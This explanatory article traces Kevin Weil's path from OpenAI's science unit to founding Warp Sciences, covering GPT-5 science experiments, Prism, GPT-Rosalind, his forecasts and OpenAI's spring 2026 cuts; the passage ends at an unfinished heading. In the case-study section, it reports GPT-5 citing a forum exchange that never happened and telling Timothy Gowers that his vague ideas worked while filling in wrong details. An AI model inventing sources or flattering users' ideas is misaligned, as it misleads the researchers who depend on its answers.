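# Kevin Weil's move from OpenAI's science unit to Warp Sciences

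## Who Kevin Weil is and how drug molecules are made

Kevin Weil is a technology executive who was chief product officer of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, and then founded and led its science unit, OpenAI for Science. He left on 17 April 2026, when OpenAI broke the unit up. On 22 October 2026 he launched Warp Sciences, a company that plans to make and test drug molecules for other firms in a laboratory run largely by robots. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Ex-OpenAI science head Kevin Weil launches Warp Sciences with $215M* that the company had raised $215 million.

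### Career before the science unit

Weil has a bachelor's degree in physics and mathematics from Harvard and a master's in physics from Stanford, according to Cisco (2025), the network-equipment maker whose board he joined that May. His early jobs, listed in a speaker biography for Webex's *Discovery & AI*, were in software engineering and data science at the Stanford Linear Accelerator Center, Microsoft Research and two smaller companies, Tropos Networks and Cooliris.

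Weil joined Twitter in 2009 as one of its first 50 employees and rose to senior vice president of product. In January 2016, Twitter's chief executive, Jack Dorsey, confirmed in a tweet that Weil and three other senior executives were leaving (Fortune, *Jack Dorsey Confirms 4 Twitter Execs Are Leaving*, 2016). Two days later, Engadget's *Twitter's product head is jumping to Instagram* (2016) reported that Weil was joining Instagram. It said that Twitter had not fired him and that he had accepted Instagram's offer well before news of the departures got out.

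Weil held two posts between Instagram and OpenAI. He first moved within Facebook, Instagram's owner, to its payments project, where he co-founded Libra, a planned cryptocurrency later renamed Diem, and ran product for Novi, the digital wallet that went with it. From April 2021 to May 2024 he was president of product and business at Planet Labs, which photographs the Earth every day from its own satellites. Some accounts wrongly have him going straight from Instagram to OpenAI, including the biography on OpenAI's event page *Using AI to Fast-Track Scientific Breakthroughs* (2025), which puts him at Instagram "prior to joining OpenAI".

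The best source for these dates is Cisco's *2025 Proxy Statement* (2025), a document for shareholders, which lists Weil at Instagram and then Novi from March 2016 to April 2021, and at Planet for the next three years. Two announcements from the time agree with it. Planet introduced him as coming from Facebook's payments work, and OpenAI (2024) described him as "most recently" at Planet when it hired him. The missing years at Planet matter a little here because the company owned machines that collected data about the physical world and sold that data, which is closer to Warp's plan than anything at a social network.

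Weil was OpenAI's chief product officer from June 2024 to October 2025, leading the teams that turned its models into products such as ChatGPT and the coding tool Codex. He then worked full time on the science unit. None of his listed jobs was in chemistry or drug development. Warp co-founder Solomon Reisberg brings that experience, having been a medicinal chemistry leader at Terremoto Biosciences (Kumar, 2026, *DJ Patil, Manohar Paluri co-found firm to accelerate drug discovery*).

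### From target to medicine

A small-molecule drug is a medicine made of a compact molecule that chemists build by synthesis. Most pills are of this kind. (Antibody drugs, which are much larger and which living cells produce, need different laboratories and different skills.)

Work on such a drug usually begins with a target, most often a protein that the disease depends on, such as an enzyme that has become too active. Researchers then look for molecules that stick to the target and change what it does. They may test a large collection of compounds on it, or use a computer model to find candidates. A molecule that acts on the target well enough to be worth improving is called a lead.

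A lead is almost never fit to be a medicine. It may need an impossibly large dose, act on other proteins as well, or break down in the liver within minutes. So chemists make and test analogs, which are variants of the lead with a small change to the structure, to find one that is potent, safe and practical enough to develop. This stage is called lead optimization, and according to Stanciuc it often involves hundreds or thousands of analogs. *Warp Sciences bets robotics can onshore drug discovery* (O'Shei, 2026) describes Warp's planned service as synthesizing analogs for this stage.

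The best analog becomes a candidate, which toxicologists test in animals to look for organ damage and estimate what dose might be safe in people. Everything up to this point is preclinical, meaning before human trials. Human trials normally have three phases. Phase 1 gives the drug to a small group, often healthy volunteers, mainly to check its safety. Phase 2 looks for signs of benefit in patients and helps settle the dose. Phase 3 compares the drug with a placebo or an existing treatment in a much larger group. Its results are usually the main evidence regulators use to decide whether doctors may prescribe the drug. Most drugs that enter human trials never reach approval.

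The whole process takes around 10 to 15 years and costs more than $2 billion on average, according to SiliconANGLE (2025). Fortune (2026) reported that, as of May 2026, no drug discovered by AI had got through human trials to approval. This is weaker evidence against AI than it sounds, because a project that began in 2020 would not be due to finish until the 2030s, however good its molecule was.

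### Two rounds with an imagined lead

Lead optimization repeats a design-make-test cycle. Chemists choose some analogs, synthesize them, measure them and use the results to choose the next ones. The following example is invented, but its numbers are of a typical size.

Suppose the target is an enzyme that causes inflammation when it is too active. The lead has a flat core that fits into a groove in the enzyme. A methoxy group, which is an oxygen atom bonded to a carbon with three hydrogens, is attached to one side of the core. A short linker on the other side connects the core to a benzene ring, a hexagon of six carbon atoms, and this ring extends into a small pocket in the enzyme.

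The chemists measure three things for every molecule:

- Potency. They add the molecule to the enzyme at rising concentrations and note the concentration at which the enzyme works at half its normal rate. The unit is the nanomolar (nM), and a lower number means a stronger molecule. The lead scores 2,000 nM, and the team wants something below 100.
- Selectivity. They repeat the test on a closely related enzyme that the body needs, and divide the second number by the first. The lead scores 4,000 nM there, so its selectivity is only 2. The team wants 100.
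- Stability. They mix the molecule with enzymes from human liver and time how long it takes for half of it to disappear. For the lead that is 10 minutes, and the team wants about an hour.

In round one, the chemists keep the core and linker the same and change the ring to find out whether the pocket has spare room. The ring has five free corners, but because it is symmetrical, only three are different: the one next to the linker, the one after that, and the one at the far end. So they make three analogs, A, B and C, each with a chlorine atom at a different one of these corners.

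| Molecule | Change | Target enzyme (nM) | Related enzyme (nM) | Half-life with liver enzymes (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lead | none | 2,000 | 4,000 | 10 |
| A | chlorine next to the linker | 2,500 | 4,000 | 10 |
| B | chlorine at the middle corner | 150 | 3,000 | 12 |
| C | chlorine at the far end | over 10,000 | 6,000 | 11 |
| D | B without the methoxy group | 1,100 | 9,000 | 70 |
| E | B with two fluorines on the methoxy group | 90 | 2,700 | 55 |
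| F | B with the methoxy group one carbon longer | 200 | 2,500 | 8 |

B is about 13 times as potent as the lead, and its selectivity is 20, compared with the lead's 2. This is probably because the pocket has a hollow beside the middle corner and a wall at the far end, which would also explain why C does so badly. If C had done best, the next batch would probably have had larger groups at the far end, to test how far the space extended.

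Stability has barely changed, though, so the liver enzymes are probably attacking some other part of the molecule. The chemists put the leftovers from that test through a mass spectrometer, an instrument that weighs molecules, and find that B has lost the carbon from its methoxy group. So in round two they keep B's chlorine where it is and change only the methoxy group, in three ways. D has no methoxy group. E has fluorine in place of two of the group's hydrogens, which makes it harder for liver enzymes to break. F has an extra carbon in the group, in case the groove has room for it.

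D solves the stability problem, but its potency falls from 150 nM to 1,100 nM. The methoxy group must have been helping the molecule bind to the enzyme. F is no better than B on any count. E still binds well and lasts 55 minutes, so round three starts from E. Its selectivity is still only 30, and the obvious next thing to try is changing the linker, which nobody has done yet. The team would also want to check how well E dissolves, since chlorine and fluorine tend to make a molecule greasier.

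Real projects make more analogs per round and measure more properties, but the problem with D is typical. A change that fixes one property often damages another, which is a large part of why projects make so many analogs.

Choosing D, E and F might take an afternoon, but making them takes far longer. The work happens in a wet lab, a laboratory where people or machines handle physical substances. Each analog needs its own series of reactions, usually with a purification along the way and a final check that the product is the right one. Some changes take much less work than others. If the ring goes on in the last reaction, the chemists can make a large stock of the rest of the molecule and attach a different ring to each portion. A change to the core may send them back to the first step. O'Shei similarly contrasts design, which is fast on a computer cluster, with confirmation, which still depends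 on manual chemistry.

One way to shorten the loop is an autonomous lab, in which software chooses the experiments and machines carry out most of them. The University of Toronto has one for medicinal chemistry. It designs and synthesizes small molecules in parallel, measures how strongly and selectively they bind to a protein, and uses the results to retrain its AI models. It skips purification, a slow step, and tests the raw reaction mixture instead. Leftover ingredients could presumably affect the readings, so a promising result would need a second test on pure material.

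### Why drugmakers pay others to do it

A contract research organization, or CRO, does research for drugmakers for a fee. In lead optimization, the client typically sends the CRO the structures it wants. The CRO's chemists work out how to make them, produce a small amount of each, check the purity, and either ship the samples or test them on site. The client normally owns the resulting molecules. Other CROs run animal studies or manage human trials. Warp is starting as a preclinical CRO, and Kumar quotes the company as saying, "We're not developing drugs of our own."

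Companies usually buy synthesis from outside because of price and speed, the same reasons Stanciuc gives for drugmakers' long habit of sending it to China. Another reason is that the number of chemists a project needs can change sharply. It may need many during lead optimization and hardly any once a candidate goes into animals or the project fails. A large drugmaker can move its chemists to another program, but a biotech company with 15 employees and one target can't, and it may not have a laboratory, so it hires outside chemists by the month or pays by the molecule.

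Outsourcing has drawbacks. The client has to show its molecules' structures, its most valuable secret, to a supplier that may also work for its rivals. If the CRO makes the molecules in one country and the client tests them in another, every round of the cycle includes a shipment. These concerns are part of the case for reshoring, or bringing work back to a country after it has moved abroad.

### Timeline, 2024 to October 2026

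- **10 June 2024.** OpenAI announces that Weil is joining as chief product officer.
- **12 May 2025.** Weil joins Cisco's board while still running product at OpenAI.
- **October 2025.** His time as chief product officer ends, and he continues as vice president in charge of OpenAI for Science, which he founded that year.
- **27 January 2026.** Weil presents Prism, OpenAI's writing tool for scientists, in an interview published as Latent Space's *Prism* (2026).
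- **17 April 2026.** Weil announces that he is leaving OpenAI. The head of its Sora video team announces his own departure the same day, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI's Former Product Chief and Sora Head Leave Company* (2026).
- **12 August 2026.** Weil is looking for investors at a valuation of at least $750 million for a new science startup, reports Sunil (2026), in *Former OpenAI chief product officer seeks a valuation of at least $750*.
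- **22 October 2026.** Warp Sciences launches with $215 million, at a post-money valuation of $865 million. Post-money means that the figure counts the cash the investors have just put in, so they took the company to be worth $650 million without it.

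## OpenAI for Science and what Weil said AI would do

Weil announced OpenAI for Science on 2 September 2025 in a thread on X. Weil (2025) wrote that the goal was to build "the next great scientific instrument", a platform that would use AI to speed up discovery. He gave no headcount, but said he wanted to hire "a small team of academics" to work with a small team of OpenAI's researchers. He was looking for academics who were leaders in their fields, good at explaining science and already convinced of AI's value.

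Weil's new job came with a lower title. PYMNTS's *OpenAI's Chief Product Officer to Lead Science Discovery Group* reported that he became a vice president and that his product team, including the head of ChatGPT, answered to Fidji Simo, who had arrived in August as chief executive of applications. Weil also planned to work as a researcher under Sébastien Bubeck, a mathematician at OpenAI, "to learn the craft". The handover probably took about a month. Cisco's shareholder document gives October as the end of his product job, and in February 2026, in the recorded talk Cisco's *Enterprise & AI* (2026), he said he had been working on science for "three or four months".

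One of the first outside scientists to join was Alex Lupsasca, a black hole physicist who kept his professorship at Vanderbilt University, as The Decoder reported. Others came on leave from their universities. Weil told Cisco's audience that he needed them because, on problems nobody has solved, a model is wrong about as often as it is right, and very few people can tell which. He couldn't do it himself, even in physics, his own field.

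By March 2026 the unit was doing AI research and building software for scientists. In an interview for Accelerate Science Now's *EP 15* (2026), Weil described it as first and foremost an AI research team, in which working mathematicians, physicists and biologists helped make the models better at their subjects. He added that the staff might attempt some large problems of their own, partly because using the models as other scientists do would show them what to fix. *OpenAI exec envisions 25 years of science in 5* (Buntz, 2026) reports that the unit also had partnerships with the US Department of Energy and Los Alamos National Laboratory.

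### The Erdős post, October 2025

Weil made the unit's best-known mistake about six weeks after it started. It concerned Paul Erdős, a Hungarian mathematician who died in 1996 and left more than a thousand open problems, some minor and some famous. The mathematician Thomas Bloom keeps a website that lists them and marks each as open or solved.

On 12 October 2025 Bubeck accurately posted that GPT-5 Pro, a version of OpenAI's main model that thinks for longer before it answers, had "solved" (his quotation marks) Erdős problem 339 by discovering that someone had solved it 20 years earlier. Mark Sellke, a colleague, then reported that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten Erdős problems "listed as open" and made partial progress on eleven others. Weil relayed this as "GPT-5 just found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems", as quoted in eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus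 for Hype* (2025), and added that all of them had been open for decades.

Weil's post was wrong to call the problems "previously unsolved" when they were only "listed as open". Bloom replied that the post was "a dramatic misrepresentation". He explained that "open" on his site means only that he doesn't know of a paper with the solution. GPT-5 had found such papers. Demis Hassabis, head of Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, called the episode embarrassing, and Meta's Yann LeCun joked about it. Weil deleted the post, and OpenAI staff who had repeated the claim apologized (Nusca, 2025, *Did OpenAI's latest AI model solve famously difficult math problems?*).

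The searches themselves were impressive, as Bloom said in the same exchange. *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (Bubeck, Coester and colleagues, 2025) later described why some of the papers had been hard to find. The solution to problem 1043 was a side remark between two theorems in a 1961 paper, and most of the work behind it was in an earlier paper in German, which GPT-5 translated and explained. The paper that settled problem 515 never mentions Erdős or his problem. It proves a more general result in different vocabulary, so a search for the problem's own terms would probably have missed it. For problem 750, GPT-5 found a result about a slightly different question and supplied the short missing step itself.

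Weil took a humbler tone afterwards. In The Decoder's *2026 will be for science what 2025 was for software engineering*, he presents GPT-5 as a sparring partner for researchers, not an oracle. By then OpenAI was trying to make the model offer its ideas as suggestions. This episode is a poor basis for judging today's models, though, because seven months later an OpenAI model disproved an Erdős conjecture that was really open.

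### The GPT-5 case studies, November 2025

*Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* came out on 20 November 2025. It had 14 authors, including Weil, and collected examples from mathematics, physics, astronomy, computer science, biology and materials science. The examples range from results that GPT-5 rediscovered to four new results in mathematics.

Bubeck's own test involved gradient descent, a method for finding the lowest point of a function by taking repeated steps downhill. The number η sets the step length, and L measures how quickly the slope can change. Three other mathematicians had studied which values of η ensure that no step lowers the function by more than the step before it. The first version of their paper guaranteed this for η up to 1/L and showed that it can fail above 1.75/L. Bubeck gave GPT-5 Pro that version and asked for a better guarantee.

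After 17 and a half minutes it returned a proof for every η up to 1.5/L. The proof subtracts an upper bound on the second step's drop from a lower bound on the first step's drop. If g and g′ are the slopes before and after the first step, the first drop exceeds the second by at least (3/(2L) − η) × |g′ − g|², which cannot be negative when η is at most 1.5/L. Bubeck checked the proof, and it was correct. He thought some experts could have found it in hours, but most would have needed a few days.

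But the three mathematicians had already published a second version, which raised the guarantee to 1.75/L. Bubeck knew this and had picked the paper to see whether GPT-5 could get from the first version to the second. It got about halfway. Weil had used the same example in his September thread, where he wrote that GPT-5 Pro had improved a bound in one of Bubeck's papers by 50%. Weil didn't mention the second version, and the paper wasn't Bubeck's. He made the same kind of slip in the Erdős post six weeks later, but nobody seems to have made a fuss about the earlier one.

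Lupsasca tested GPT-5 Pro on an equation for waves around a spinning black hole, in which he had recently found hidden symmetries (transformations that turn one solution into another). The model thought for five minutes and wrongly answered that there were none. He then gave it the easier version of the equation for empty space, which it solved in about ten minutes. When he repeated the hard question in the same conversation, it found the full answer in 18 minutes. On OpenAI's podcast *How AI is accelerating scientific discovery today and what's ahead* (2025), Lupsasca said this had made him want to get involved. A person had to suggest trying the easier version first, although he pointed out that it was the obvious place to start and that he had started there himself.

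The main biological example came from the immunologist Derya Unutmaz. His laboratory had grown human T cells with a compound that interferes with their use of sugar, and couldn't explain why so many became one inflammatory type. Given a chart of the results, GPT-5 Pro proposed a mechanism. From other data, it also correctly predicted that a short dose of the compound would make engineered T cells better at killing cancer cells. Unutmaz's laboratory had already done that experiment but hadn't published it, which makes the prediction a fair test of the model's reasoning, though the answer was known only because people had done the work in a wet lab.

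Two of the sections are cautionary. The computer scientists Venkatesan Guruswami and Parikshit Gopalan asked GPT-5 about a problem on error-correcting codes. It gave a wrong answer and faulty arguments for it, one of which relied on an online forum exchange that never happened. When they objected, it produced an elegant and correct proof. They later learned that the mathematician Noga Alon had published exactly the same proof almost three years earlier, and GPT-5 had apparently reproduced it without recognizing the source. Timothy Gowers, who holds a Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, wrote that a language model had not yet made a decisive contribution to his work, though it had saved him one to three hours on one step of a proof. When he gave it vague ideas, it tended to respond that they worked and to fill in details that turned out to be wrong when he checked them.

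In OpenAI's *Early experiments in accelerating science with GPT‑5* (2025), Weil highlighted some of the new results. Sellke and Mehtaab Sawhney were stuck on the last step of an Erdős problem, this time an unsolved one, and GPT-5 gave them the idea that completed the proof. GPT-5 also found a new example in which a common decision-making method fails. Weil warned that the cases were hand-picked, so they can't show how often a scientist who tries GPT-5 will get anything useful.

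He was also frank about this on the podcast. If a model solves a problem in only 5% of attempts, a researcher would need about 14 attempts for an even chance of seeing a correct answer. Most people give up after three and conclude that the problem is beyond the model. Repeating the question only helps someone who can recognize the right answer, which is presumably another reason the unit wanted specialists.

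### Prism, January 2026

OpenAI launched Prism, a free website for writing scientific papers, on 27 January 2026. Many mathematicians and physicists write in LaTeX, where they type formatting commands along with the text and a program turns both into finished pages. OpenAI had bought Crixet, an online LaTeX editor, and built its GPT-5.2 model into it.

The model has access to the whole paper as the author works. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Prism* (2026), it can redraft passages, check the argument, look for related papers, fix equations and citations, and turn a photographed whiteboard diagram into LaTeX code. Any number of co-authors can edit at once. Anyone with a ChatGPT account could use Prism at launch, and OpenAI planned to charge for more powerful features later.

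OpenAI published no performance figures with the launch, so there was no evidence of how much time Prism saved or whether papers written in it were any better. Weil based his argument for it on his years in consumer products. He told Accelerate Science Now that a good model isn't enough, because people use software that solves a problem they have every day, and few companies bother to make good tools for scientists. That seems right, but Prism speeds up the writing, which comes near the end of a project, and would do almost nothing for a chemist who is waiting for the next batch of analogs.

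### GPT-Rosalind, April 2026

GPT-Rosalind was closer to the work that Warp now wants to do. OpenAI released it on 16 April 2026, the day before Weil announced his departure and the unit broke up. It is a version of OpenAI's reasoning models for biology and drug discovery, named after Rosalind Franklin, whose X-ray work helped reveal the structure of DNA. According to Axios' *OpenAI launches new AI model for life sciences research* (2026), Joy Jiao, OpenAI's life sciences research lead, said its purpose was better basic reasoning in fields such as biochemistry and genomics.

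OpenAI at first offered the model only to US business customers that passed a safety review, because a model that helps design medicines could also help someone design a pathogen. Customers had to be doing legitimate research, have controls against misuse and limit the model to approved users. OpenAI was working with organizations including Amgen, Moderna and the Allen Institute. Everyone else could use a free add-on that connected OpenAI's ordinary models to more than 50 scientific databases and tools.

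OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026) gave results from three outside tests:

- **BixBench**, which covers the analysis of biological data. GPT-Rosalind had the best score of any model with a published result.
- **LABBench2**, which has 11 kinds of research task, such as finding papers and planning experiments. It beat GPT-5.4, OpenAI's general model, on six of them. The largest gain was in designing the DNA pieces and enzymes for cloning a gene.
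- **A test with Dyno Therapeutics**, a gene therapy company, on RNA sequences that nobody had published. The model had to predict what sequences would do and then propose new ones. OpenAI compared the best of ten submissions with 57 earlier scores from human experts. It ranked above the 95th percentile for prediction and at about the 84th for new sequences.

The Dyno test is the most convincing, because the model could not have seen the answers in training. Taking the best of ten attempts inflates the result, though, and a company would need some way of knowing which attempt to trust. The LABBench2 result is less impressive than it first looks, because the specialized model beat the general one on only six of 11 tasks. None of the three tests required choosing analogs for a small-molecule drug and then making them.

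GPT-Rosalind remained in development after the science unit ended. OpenAI later gave the model GPT-5.5's coding and tool-using abilities, according to OpenAI's *Introducing new capabilities to GPT‑Rosalind*, and opened it to eligible organizations worldwide on 11 September 2026.

### Weil's forecasts, November 2025 to March 2026

Weil repeatedly said that AI could fit 25 years of science into five, and that it would change science in 2026 as it had changed programming in 2025.

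- **20 November 2025, the OpenAI Podcast.** Weil described the unit's mission as helping scientists to do "the next, say, 25 years of scientific research" in five. This was an aim. He also made a firmer prediction, that the next 12 months would bring "profound changes in the way that science is done", first in mathematics, theoretical physics and computer science, and with a beginning in the life and physical sciences. For that to come true, researchers in the first group would have to be working in a clearly different way by November 2026, and some laboratories would have to be starting to.
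- **16 December 2025, an OpenAI Forum session.** The notice for the event, OpenAI's *AI in Science & Research* (2025), gave his ambition as to "compress 25 years of scientific progress into 5". The test is the same as for the November version, and still has no start date.
- **27 January 2026, the Latent Space podcast.** On the day Prism came out, Weil told Latent Space that AI for science in 2026 "is going to look a lot like 2025 for Software Engineering". This is mainly a forecast about use. It comes true if, by the end of 2026, scientists who don't work with AI are falling behind those who do.
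- **3 February 2026, Cisco's AI Summit.** Here the longer forecast got its date. If the compression worked, Weil said, we would be "in 2030 with the technology and the science of 2050". That would take about five times the normal rate of progress, kept up from 2026 to 2030 and across many fields.
- **The same talk, on robotic laboratories.** Weil described AI choosing experiments, robot arms running them, and the results going back to the AI for the next round. "We're going to see it this year," he said, and it would be the norm "very soon". One working example in 2026 is enough for the first half. The second half needs most experimental laboratories to operate this way, and "very soon" sets no deadline.
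- **4 March 2026, a public lecture at UCLA.** In Weil (2026), in *AI for Mathematical and Scientific Discovery*, he predicted that soon "we'll hardly ever mention when a result came about through interactions with AI". This would be true once journals and reporters stopped treating AI's part in a discovery as news.
- **10 March 2026, Accelerate Science Now.** The unit's mission, Weil said, was to "see 100 scientists win 100 Nobel Prizes using our technology". He set no date. The three science prizes can have at most nine winners a year between them, so 100 winners would take at least 12 years even if every one of them had used OpenAI's models.

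Weil explained the software comparison at Cisco's summit. He said that a programmer who had AI write most of their code was an early adopter at the start of 2025, and that one who didn't was falling behind by December. He expected scientists to go through the same change in 2026, but cautioned that AI would not have "solved science" by then. A survey of working scientists could measure adoption fairly well, but it would be a weak test of discovery, because scientists can adopt a tool quickly and still make discoveries at the old rate.

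The 25-year forecast is harder to test, because there is no agreed measure of how much science is done in a year. One way is to count something that matters in a single field and compare the rate with the past. The forecast looks close to impossible for medicines. Drugs take so long to develop that, when Weil made the forecast, researchers had already started work on nearly all of those that will reach patients by 2030. His plan for AI and robots did not shorten human trials.

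Mathematics is a much better place to look, since a proof needs no trials.

### Mathematics after the Erdős post

At Cisco's summit, Weil cited a run of results from January 2026, when mathematicians used GPT-5.2 on the Erdős problems and this time got actual proofs. Buntz counted 11 problems that Bloom's site had marked as solved with AI's involvement since Christmas. Terence Tao, a Fields medalist at UCLA who checked some of the work, called them the "lowest hanging fruit", problems with short proofs by standard methods that nobody had got around to. Weil agreed with Tao in his March lecture. His own count of 20 or 30 included problems whose solutions were already in the literature.

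In February, ten mathematicians set a harder test. They published ten questions from their own research, keeping their answers offline, and gave AI companies a week to have their models solve them without human help. OpenAI entered an unreleased model and at first believed it had solved six. Somebody found a mistake in one almost immediately, so by March Weil was claiming five. He still said "we believe" because checking the proofs was slow.

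OpenAI's models also produced a result in physics that month. Andrew Strominger of Harvard suspected that a certain interaction between gluons, the particles that hold protons together, could occur under conditions where physicists had long assumed its probability was zero. His formulas became unmanageable as he added particles. While he and two colleagues were flying to OpenAI to work on the problem, Lupsasca tried it on GPT-5.2 Pro, which guessed a simple formula for any number of particles. A stronger internal model proved the formula before the plane landed, and the visitors spent their week checking the answer.

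In May 2026, an internal OpenAI model disproved the unit distance conjecture, which Erdős had posed in 1946. The conjecture concerns how many pairs among n points on a flat surface can lie exactly one unit apart. Erdős thought the largest possible number grows only barely faster than n. For any fixed ε above zero, it should stay below n^(1+ε) once n is large enough. Disproving this requires arrangements that beat n^(1+ε) for some fixed ε above zero and arbitrarily large n. This time the solution did not come from a forgotten German paper, and nine outside mathematicians verified the proof, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning* (2026).

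Bigger results followed, including a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a long-standing claim in algebra. The counterexample, found with Anthropic's model Fable by July 2026, showed that the conjecture is false in three or more dimensions. Tao wrote in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026) that the counterexample was very quick to verify and highly unlikely to be found by brute force.

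Weil had also joked at Cisco's summit about how fast people get used to AI. He said it had begun to solve open problems, and people were already responding, "yeah but it's not the Riemann hypothesis, right?" The hypothesis dates from 1859, concerns the distribution of the prime numbers, and was the most famous open problem in mathematics. On 20 November 2026, nine and a half months after the summit, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic released a proof he had found with the company's model Claude, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). He had written it in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and Lean's community certified it the next day.

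*Quantifying the mathocalypse* (2026), by an analyst who writes as djbinder, tried to measure the change by ranking open problems by how often papers mention them and looking at the top 100. Mathematicians and AI had resolved 32 of those in the previous six months, more than in all of 1992 to 2025. By that count, mathematics has gone well past "25 years in five" within about a year of Weil's first using the phrase. The choice of problems matters, and people may have picked ones that suit AI, but only a very different list would reverse the result.

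Weil deserves credit for this forecast, at least in mathematics, where he was if anything too cautious. He had left OpenAI before most of the progress happened, and the proof of the Riemann hypothesis came from a competitor. The progress in mathematics is also weak evidence for his forecasts in chemistry and biology, where results can take longer to check. The Lean community confirmed the Riemann proof in a day, while a chemist may wait weeks for someone to make a promising analog.

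## Why Weil left OpenAI in April 2026

Weil announced that he was leaving in a post on X on Friday 17 April 2026. He wrote that OpenAI for Science was being "decentralized into other research teams", and nobody has reported him giving any other reason. The rest of what the press quoted was warm. He called his two years at the company "mind-expanding" and, according to Sunil, wrote that faster science would be "one of the most stunningly positive outcomes of our push to AGI". (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can match people at most tasks.)

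OpenAI gave a similar account. A spokesperson described the change as folding the unit's work into the groups that handle model development, product and infrastructure, Quartz reported. So some of the work went to product teams, whereas Weil's wording implies that it all went to research teams. OpenAI doesn't seem to have published a list of who went where.

Neither account shows whether OpenAI decided to break up the unit before or after Weil decided to leave. OpenAI probably decided first, since it had already begun closing other projects and Weil had been talking about the unit as something with a long future. About five weeks before he left, he gave an interview to Accelerate Science Now in which he hoped for 100 Nobel Prizes. It came out on 29 April, after he had left. Even if he was already planning to leave when he gave the interview, he would hardly have said so on a podcast.

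### What happened to Prism

OpenAI moved Prism, the unit's writing tool for scientists, and its staff to the team behind Codex, the company's coding tool. The move was part of a plan to bundle apps such as Prism and the Atlas web browser into one "super app", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI loses three executives in one swoop*.

This made some technical sense. Neowin's *OpenAI's Prism update adds Codex CLI for end-to-end research automation* reported that in March OpenAI had built Codex into Prism, so that researchers could run code, analyze data and make figures without leaving their paper. OpenAI was also turning Codex into a general work app. OpenAI's *Codex for almost everything* describes a version that can find open comments in a user's Google Docs, look up the background in Slack and list what to do first.

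Prism stayed available after the breakup, though. According to OpenAI's *Troubleshooting and Getting Help in Prism*, a help page from about late May, people with personal accounts could still use it, and businesses and universities would get it "in the near future". The page also listed a link to Git, the system programmers use to track versions, as a high priority. Either OpenAI still planned to develop Prism then, or the page was out of date.

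By 30 October OpenAI had added a notice to Prism's launch page that it would shut the service down on 1 January 2027, just over 11 months after releasing it. OpenAI will then delete the data, so users have to export any projects they want to keep, according to the Japanese software site 窓の杜's *OpenAI、科学論文執筆環境「Prism」を2027年1月1日で終了* (2026). A guide to moving to Codex is available.

The replacement doesn't suit everyone. A Linux user complained on OpenAI's forum, in *Prism-style LaTeX/scientific writing workflow is painful in Codex CLI*, that Prism's built-in LaTeX display was moving to the Codex desktop app, which didn't run on Linux. The version of Codex that did run on Linux could edit LaTeX files but had no live preview of the finished page. Linux is common in scientific computing, so the change hurts some of the people Prism was meant for.

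### OpenAI's other cuts that spring

By April OpenAI's leaders were calling projects outside the main business "side quests" and closing them, according to The Next Web's *Three more senior executives leave OpenAI*. The best known was Sora, an app that made videos from written descriptions. It had peaked at around a million users before falling below 500,000, and it cost roughly $1 million a day to run. OpenAI decided in March to close it, shut the app on 26 April, and set 24 September as the end date for the API, which let other companies' software use Sora.

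A million dollars a day is about $365 million a year, less than 3% of the $14 billion OpenAI expected to lose in 2026, so closing Sora would not fix the company's finances. The Decoder attributed the decision to a shortage of computing capacity, which is a more convincing explanation because OpenAI couldn't use the chips for other work while they were making videos.

OpenAI wanted those chips for coding tools and business customers. Businesses already provided more than 40% of its revenue, which was running at over $25 billion a year, and their share was on course to reach half by the end of 2026. Its rival Anthropic had reached $30 billion a year in revenue while spending about a quarter as much on training models, and its programming tool, Claude Code, was winning over developers. OpenAI was also considering selling shares to the public, which would make losses harder to justify.

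Prism fitted badly into this because it was free and made for people writing scientific papers. GPT-Rosalind, the drug-discovery model, fitted much better because it was for business customers, and OpenAI kept developing it. Nobody seems to have published what the science unit cost, so it's hard to tell how much the breakup had to do with saving money or chips.

Two other executives announced their departures on the same Friday. Bill Peebles, who had led Sora, argued that the kind of research behind it needs space away from the company's main roadmap, Sunil reported. Srinivas Narayanan, chief technology officer for business applications, wanted to look after his parents before deciding what to do next. Peebles' argument would apply just as well to a science unit, but there is no report of Weil making it.

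Senior people kept leaving or changing jobs for months. Fidji Simo, who had taken charge of Weil's old product team, went on medical leave in early April and stepped down in July. Brad Lightcap moved from chief operating officer to a "special projects" role in April, then left in August (Forlini, 2026, *Long-time OpenAI exec Brad Lightcap is leaving the ChatGPT maker*). OpenAI also continued to close products, announcing the end of its Atlas browser in July, less than a year after launching it (Hale, 2026, *OpenAI shuts down its Atlas browser after not even a year*). Given these other departures and closures, the loss of the science unit and its head is weak evidence that OpenAI had turned against science in particular.

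### Did OpenAI give up on science?

The Next Web came close to saying so. It called the word "decentralised" a "corporate euphemism for dismantlement" and grouped the science unit with Sora, as exploratory work that didn't directly help OpenAI sell to businesses. That was a reasonable guess in April, but OpenAI has done a great deal of science since then:

- In May an internal model disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture.
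- In July OpenAI announced free access to its leading models for 100,000 researchers, lasting through 2027, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI gives 100,000 scientists free AI, and shows how*.
- On 28 August it launched Rosalind Workbench, a part of ChatGPT for life scientists. Torres (2026), in *No. 024*, lists its features as molecule viewers, tools for lining up genetic sequences, and a record of where each result came from.
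- On 26 October it announced three discoveries, in mathematics, computer science and physics.
- In November it published the first guest post on a new science blog, and reported laboratory tests of proteins that its general models had helped design.

The October announcement was the most ambitious of these. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* presents a result on the Kakeya conjecture, a geometry problem about shapes that contain a line segment in every direction. Another shows that the Exponential Time Hypothesis is false. This was a widely used assumption that the time a computer needs to solve one basic kind of logic puzzle must grow exponentially with the puzzle's size. A physics result concerns whether quantum chromodynamics, the theory of the force that binds quarks together, exists as a precise mathematical object.

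OpenAI described the three manuscripts as "a form of raw research data" and asked outside experts to organize groups of researchers to make sense of them. This effort indicates that the company had not given up on science. It also had a commercial reason to continue. Torres pointed out in September that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were selling products made for scientists.

A narrower version of The Next Web's claim holds up. OpenAI no longer has a separate science unit with its own head, and it is giving up a free tool that scientists in any field could use to write papers.

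### Did the work move into OpenAI's main research?

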